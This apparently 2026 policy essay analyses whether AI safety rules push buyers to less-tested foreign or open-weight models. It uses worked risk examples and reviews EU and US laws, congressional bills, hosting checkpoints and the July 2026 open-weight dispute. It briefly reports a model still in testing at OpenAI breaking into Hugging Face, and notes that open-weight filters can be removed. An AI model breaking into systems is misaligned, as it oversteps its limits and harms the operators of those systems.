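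The middle rows roughly match the cost of real safeguards. Anthropic's redesigned filters add about 1% to computing and its original ones added 23.7%, so prices might rise by about that much if they followed computing costs. The example assumes an elasticity of 1.5, which is higher than the estimates of 0.7 and 1.1 from OpenRouter's customers, and that every lost unit goes abroad. Some buyers would instead move to another domestic model that follows the same rule, and some would use less AI. If the elasticity were 0.7 and only half of the lost use went abroad, a 20% price rise would move 7 units to foreign models and end another 7, leaving a total risk of 68.6. That is lower than if nobody had responded, though people would also lose the benefits of the 7 abandoned units.

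The risk of the foreign models matters as much as the number of buyers who choose them. If they were as safe as the tested domestic ones, total risk would stay at 70 however many buyers switched. If they carried a risk of 3 per unit, the gain would disappear after only 13 units had moved. CAISI's tests suggest that the risk per unit differs widely between developers.

A rule could also drive buyers away by delaying domestic models. OpenRouter's customers responded much more to a model's ability than to its price, so an outdated domestic model might lose more business than an expensive one. UK AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed leaders at hacking. If other abilities follow the same pattern, a three-month test would cut domestic developers' lead to between one and four months, and a seven-month review would eliminate it.

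The example covers leakage but not incentive erosion. Because the rule sets the risk at 0.7, a developer that loses customers can't respond by taking less care. A rule that required only a certain amount of paperwork wouldn't prevent that.

### When one model can cause a catastrophe

Counting units makes sense when harm grows with use, as it does with tonnes of carbon or bad legal advice from a chatbot, but it is misleading when a single misuse could kill thousands of people. Someone planning a biological attack needs only one capable model and will pick whichever is easiest to misuse. If a dangerous model is already online, the attacker has the same options whether 3 or 30 units of ordinary business use move to it.

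Suppose ten models could help cause a catastrophe, eight of them domestic and two foreign, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. A rule that halves the risk from each domestic model lowers the total to 5.8%. If customers then move to the two foreign models, the total stays the same unless heavier use makes a catastrophe more likely. But if another developer releases a carelessly built model with a 5% chance of catastrophe, the total rises to 10.6%, higher than before the rule.

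This counts as leakage only if the rule helped to produce the eleventh model. Customers who switch could help to produce it, because their fees fund the next generation of foreign models. In that case, the number of units that move matters mainly because of the money they bring to the least careful developer.

A rule on the leading domestic models can be valuable even if open models catch up later, because the leading models acquire dangerous abilities first. That head start gives software companies time to repair their systems against hacking, but it may achieve little in biology. Dario Amodei argues in a July 2026 post published by Anthropic that a capable model could help weaponise a virus quickly, while building defences would take years even in the best case.

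A model can also do harm before anyone sells it. The model that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing at OpenAI, so prices and border measures could not have affected it. Preventing that kind of accident depends on what developers do internally.

### What a border adjustment for AI would look like

Europe's border charge puts a price on each tonne of carbon dioxide, but no one can set a similar price on the risk from a million tokens. The practical equivalent is to require every model sold or hosted in a market to pass the same tests, whoever made it. Limits on car exhaust already work this way.

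In the example, applying the same tests to foreign models would give them the same safety costs as domestic ones and lower their risk to 0.7 per unit. The rule itself would then give buyers no reason to switch to foreign models, but they might still do so because of subsidies, efficient design or competition among hosts. A border rule would therefore reduce leakage but leave domestic developers facing cheap rivals.

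Other parts of Europe's scheme have counterparts in AI. A developer could get credit for tests it had passed abroad if an outsider could verify them, much as steel importers get credit for foreign carbon prices. A government could treat a model without test records as risky, just as Europe applies default emissions values to steel without verified figures. An American scheme would also share a limitation of Europe's, which doesn't protect European steelworks in export markets. An American developer selling in Brazil would still compete with untested rivals there.

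A foreign steelmaker can also send its clean steel to Europe and sell its dirty steel elsewhere. An AI developer could do something similar with a single model by submitting it for testing with filters switched on and then publishing the weights, which people can run without filters. A test would therefore have to examine each model in the form people will use, which for an open-weight model means a copy with its safeguards removed.

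Any such rule also needs an agency that can run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposal for testing before release, points out that the requirement could be enforced only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with new models. It adds that because there are only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. A rule that covered foreign models equally would have to cover more than those five developers.

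### Whom the laws and bills bind

Existing laws cover foreign developers on paper. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including American and other foreign companies. Its strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations). Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

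Three American states have passed similar laws, but these start at 10²⁶ operations and so cover fewer models. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major developer in the world. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives a narrower condition for Illinois, that a developer must develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly within the state. A Chinese company that posts its weights on a public website and has no business in Illinois might argue that it does none of these.

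| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The same developers as in California |
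| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The same developers, and those with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Developers, whom licensed private organisations would assess |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Developers, who would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
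| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developers, who would have to admit government evaluators |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in Congress | Large companies that run models as a service |
| Ban on Chinese models | Idea that officials reportedly considered in July | American companies that use the models |

The states' threshold measures the computing used to train a model, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that California's law would not have covered DeepSeek's latest models, although CAISI had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American ones. As developers train models more efficiently, dangerous abilities will need less computing. The threshold therefore favours the efficient foreign models that American developers complain about. California has asked for yearly reports, starting in 2027, to help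 decide whether to change the threshold.

The revenue threshold has a similar effect. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was about $105 million, far below the $500 million at which the states require a published safety framework. Smaller foreign developers can therefore release capable models under lighter duties than Anthropic or OpenAI face. Small American developers also have lighter duties, so the gap comes from size rather than nationality.

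Enforcement is likely to widen the gap between domestic and foreign developers. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum penalty for a first violation at $1 million in all three states. A company with no American staff or bank accounts could ignore even that, while OpenAI has to worry about its reputation and lawsuits in American courts. Much as Europe gives credit for foreign carbon prices, Illinois lets a developer follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's own, but it doesn't give credit for tests that a Chinese regulator required.

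The federal bills differ mostly in who would do the testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, which would all create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. It is the only one of the three aimed directly at how fast capabilities grow, and it would have the best chance of catching a problem like the Hugging Face break-in beforehand. But evaluators can't work inside a company in Beijing without China's consent. With foreign developers, the regulator would have to rely mainly on its power to block a release, which would have little effect once the weights are public.

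The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, with independent organisations doing the checks. The FRONTIER Act would also use such organisations but set no binding federal safety standards. Neither these two acts nor the SAFE AI Act would override stronger state laws. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If open-weight models keep trailing the leading models in hacking ability by the current gap, they could match today's leaders in half that time or less.

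The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) included foreign developers but would still have missed most of them. It covered any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer had to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor only if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI. Outside assessments applied only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Z.ai would have met the $50 million revenue test but probably not the $1 billion spending test. The regulator could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so it couldn't have extended the requirements to a cheaper model that turned out to be dangerous.

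That version did cover open weights. It counted publishing a model's weights as a substantial modification if that required a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and its definition of deployment included making a model available for others to copy. A 2025 bill went further. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that it would have banned developers from releasing a covered model, even as open source, unless they were complying with a government testing programme. Developers would also have had to hand over code, training data and weights on request.

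The federal government already screens American models without any of these bills. In June it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable, and in August it reportedly settled on an unpublished framework for new frontier models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

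Such informal pressure works best on companies that need the government's goodwill. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights online has no American launch for officials to hold up. This partly supports David Sacks' complaint in July that America was tying itself in knots, although the administration he advises imposed much of the burden. Informal pressure is also the arrangement most likely to cause leakage, because it delays domestic developers but not their foreign rivals.

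### Why hosts are the likely checkpoint

Downloaded weights don't pass through a port, and a company may be able to download them without paying or dealing with anyone. A government could order American websites to remove the weights, but copies would remain on other sites and on the machines of people who had already downloaded them.

Running a model is harder to hide than copying it. Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted*, point out that most users pay a hosting company to run open models because they don't want to provide the specialised chips, security, monitoring and maintenance themselves. Shao and Graylin add that Chinese developers have relied on overseas cloud companies to run much of their models' work, so they didn't have to build expensive computing clusters. An American business that uses a Chinese model through an American host also keeps its data in the United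 States.

The hosts are therefore the closest equivalent to a port. They know which models they offer, they charge for them, and many are subject to American or European law. A government could let them serve only models that have passed the required tests. It could also require them to add filters and monitor for misuse, which would restore some of the protection lost when a developer publishes a model's weights.

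Return to the case in which prices rise by 20% and 30 units move to foreign models. Suppose buyers use 24 of those units through domestic hosts and run the other 6 on their own machines. If tests and filters at the hosts bring the risk down to 0.7 per unit, total risk is

0.7 × (70 + 24) + 1.2 × 6 = 73

It was 85 without the rule for hosts. The leakage rate falls from 71% to 21%, even though the domestic developers have lost just as many customers.

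Current laws mostly ignore hosts. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the California and New York laws bind only model developers, while SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have put duties on companies that provide computing power. Those duties were mainly to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a large model. Hosts would not have had to test the models they offered.

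The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July after the Hugging Face break-in, comes closer. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that it would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that it applies only to hosted models, because nobody can switch off a copy on someone else's computer. thezvi also found that the bill measured a model's past revenue, so a new model would start out exempt. A host offering an open model for the first time would presumably start out exempt too.

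Testing open models at the companies that host them raises the question of who pays. Anthropic can recover the cost of testing Claude from the people who use it, but an open model's developer may earn nothing from its hosts. If one host paid for the tests, its competitors could offer the same model without sharing the cost, so each would wait for another to pay. A government could avoid this by running the tests itself and charging every host a fee.

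Some use would still escape a rule on hosts. Shao and Graylin describe DeepSeek's latest V4 Flash as small enough to run on cheaper hardware, and the more such models can do, the less their users need a host. Buyers could also turn to hosts in countries without the rule, as steel buyers turn to foreign mills. Checks at hosts are better at reducing ordinary accidents in business use than at stopping a determined attacker, who can buy computers or rent them under a false name.

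### The July 2026 dispute over open-weight models

These questions all came up at once after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Reports appeared that American officials might restrict Chinese open-weight models or sanction Chinese developers accused of distilling American models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Google and OpenAI at first abstained but later signed, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent company that had not.

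Amodei responded that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not help. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression, which it could do with a secret model that no American company had ever used. He also fears misuse by hackers or terrorists, who "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

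Amodei supports three other measures: tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed and from any country. The tests would exempt weaker models from startups and universities. They resemble a border adjustment, except that Amodei thinks they would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement. He thinks China could agree to tests for biological weapons risks, because those weapons threaten China too. Global coverage matters in the catastrophe case because one untested model anywhere could be enough to cause the catastrophe.

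Supporters of open models reply that such arguments serve Anthropic's business. Axios reported that Sacks was among those who accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business model. Shao and Graylin argue that competition may be the only reason to ban open models that approach the frontier, since these threaten the high prices that closed developers charge. They cite an Artificial Analysis comparison in which DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored one point below OpenAI's Luna and cost 60% less per task, even after OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. They argue that under a ban, American companies would pay more for AI than companies elsewhere.

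The signers had interests as well. Thezvi argues that companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft want models to be cheap because they sell the chips and cloud computing that models run on. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* mentions claims that OpenAI was still lobbying against open weights after signing the letter. Since each side profits from its own position, motives don't help much in deciding who is right.

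Amodei and his critics agree more about a ban than the argument suggested. In the worked example, a perfectly enforced ban would bring back the 30 lost units and lower total risk from 85 to 70, slightly better than the 73 achieved by a rule for hosts. But it would shut out foreign models that had passed every test, and it would not stop attackers, who would ignore it. American companies would also lose a tool that has sometimes helped defenders too, as when Hugging Face used a Z.ai model to analyse the break-in.

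The deeper disagreement is about whether publishing a capable model makes the world safer. The letter said that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and that broad access helps defenders. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and wants models tested before release to settle the question. He also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio into training methods that might make open weights safer.

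The same test may affect open and closed developers differently. Suppose an open model and a closed one could help equally with a biological weapon. The closed developer can pass by adding filters, but the open developer can't, because users can remove them. For the most dangerous models, a universal test could therefore amount to a ban on publishing weights. Thezvi accepts this and argues that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. Supporters of open models have reason to see the tests as a threat, even if Amodei has no interest in protectionism. Steel exporters similarly object that a border charge treats identical steel differently because of how it was made.

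### Whether oversight costs the race

Much of the argument about leakage assumes that safety rules slow domestic developers down. Gilad Abiri of Peking University's School of Transnational Law disputes this in the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Abiri argues that governments are giving up oversight to win a race with their rivals, and that doing so makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules impose large costs or delays, and racing ahead makes a country safer.

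Abiri answers the first with evidence that leads disappear quickly. On a popular ranking of chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This weakens the case for giving up permanent safeguards to win a few extra months. But it also supports the developers' complaint, because a three-month delay matters more when a lead lasts six months than when it lasts five years.

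Abiri points out that China also regulates its AI developers. Baidu waited roughly six months for approval to release its ERNIE chatbot, though most leading Chinese models later got through the process within weeks, once the paperwork had become standard. American developers are therefore competing against regulated rivals, although the Chinese rules don't require tests for catastrophic risks.

Abiri calls environmental regulation perhaps the strongest evidence against the supposed trade-off, citing California's electric-car mandate, which helped Tesla to grow, and Porter's argument that strict rules can pay for themselves. The studies of factories only partly support this, because the rules led to cleaner technology but usually left the regulated plants worse off. Tesla also gained from a rule that burdened its competitors. An AI company that sells safety tests might gain in the same way,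 while the developers that have to buy them pay more.

Abiri concedes that badly designed rules can cause harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, a US law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs, and small banks suffered most. Drug approval shows how the same requirement can come to take less time. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in 2012–2022. Abiri attributes the drop to fixed deadlines, clear expectations and enough resources for the reviewers.

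An AI testing agency would face the same staffing problem. Suppose each test takes three weeks and the agency can run two at a time. If five developers submit models in the same week, the last one waits nine weeks for its result, though the rule itself requires no more than three.
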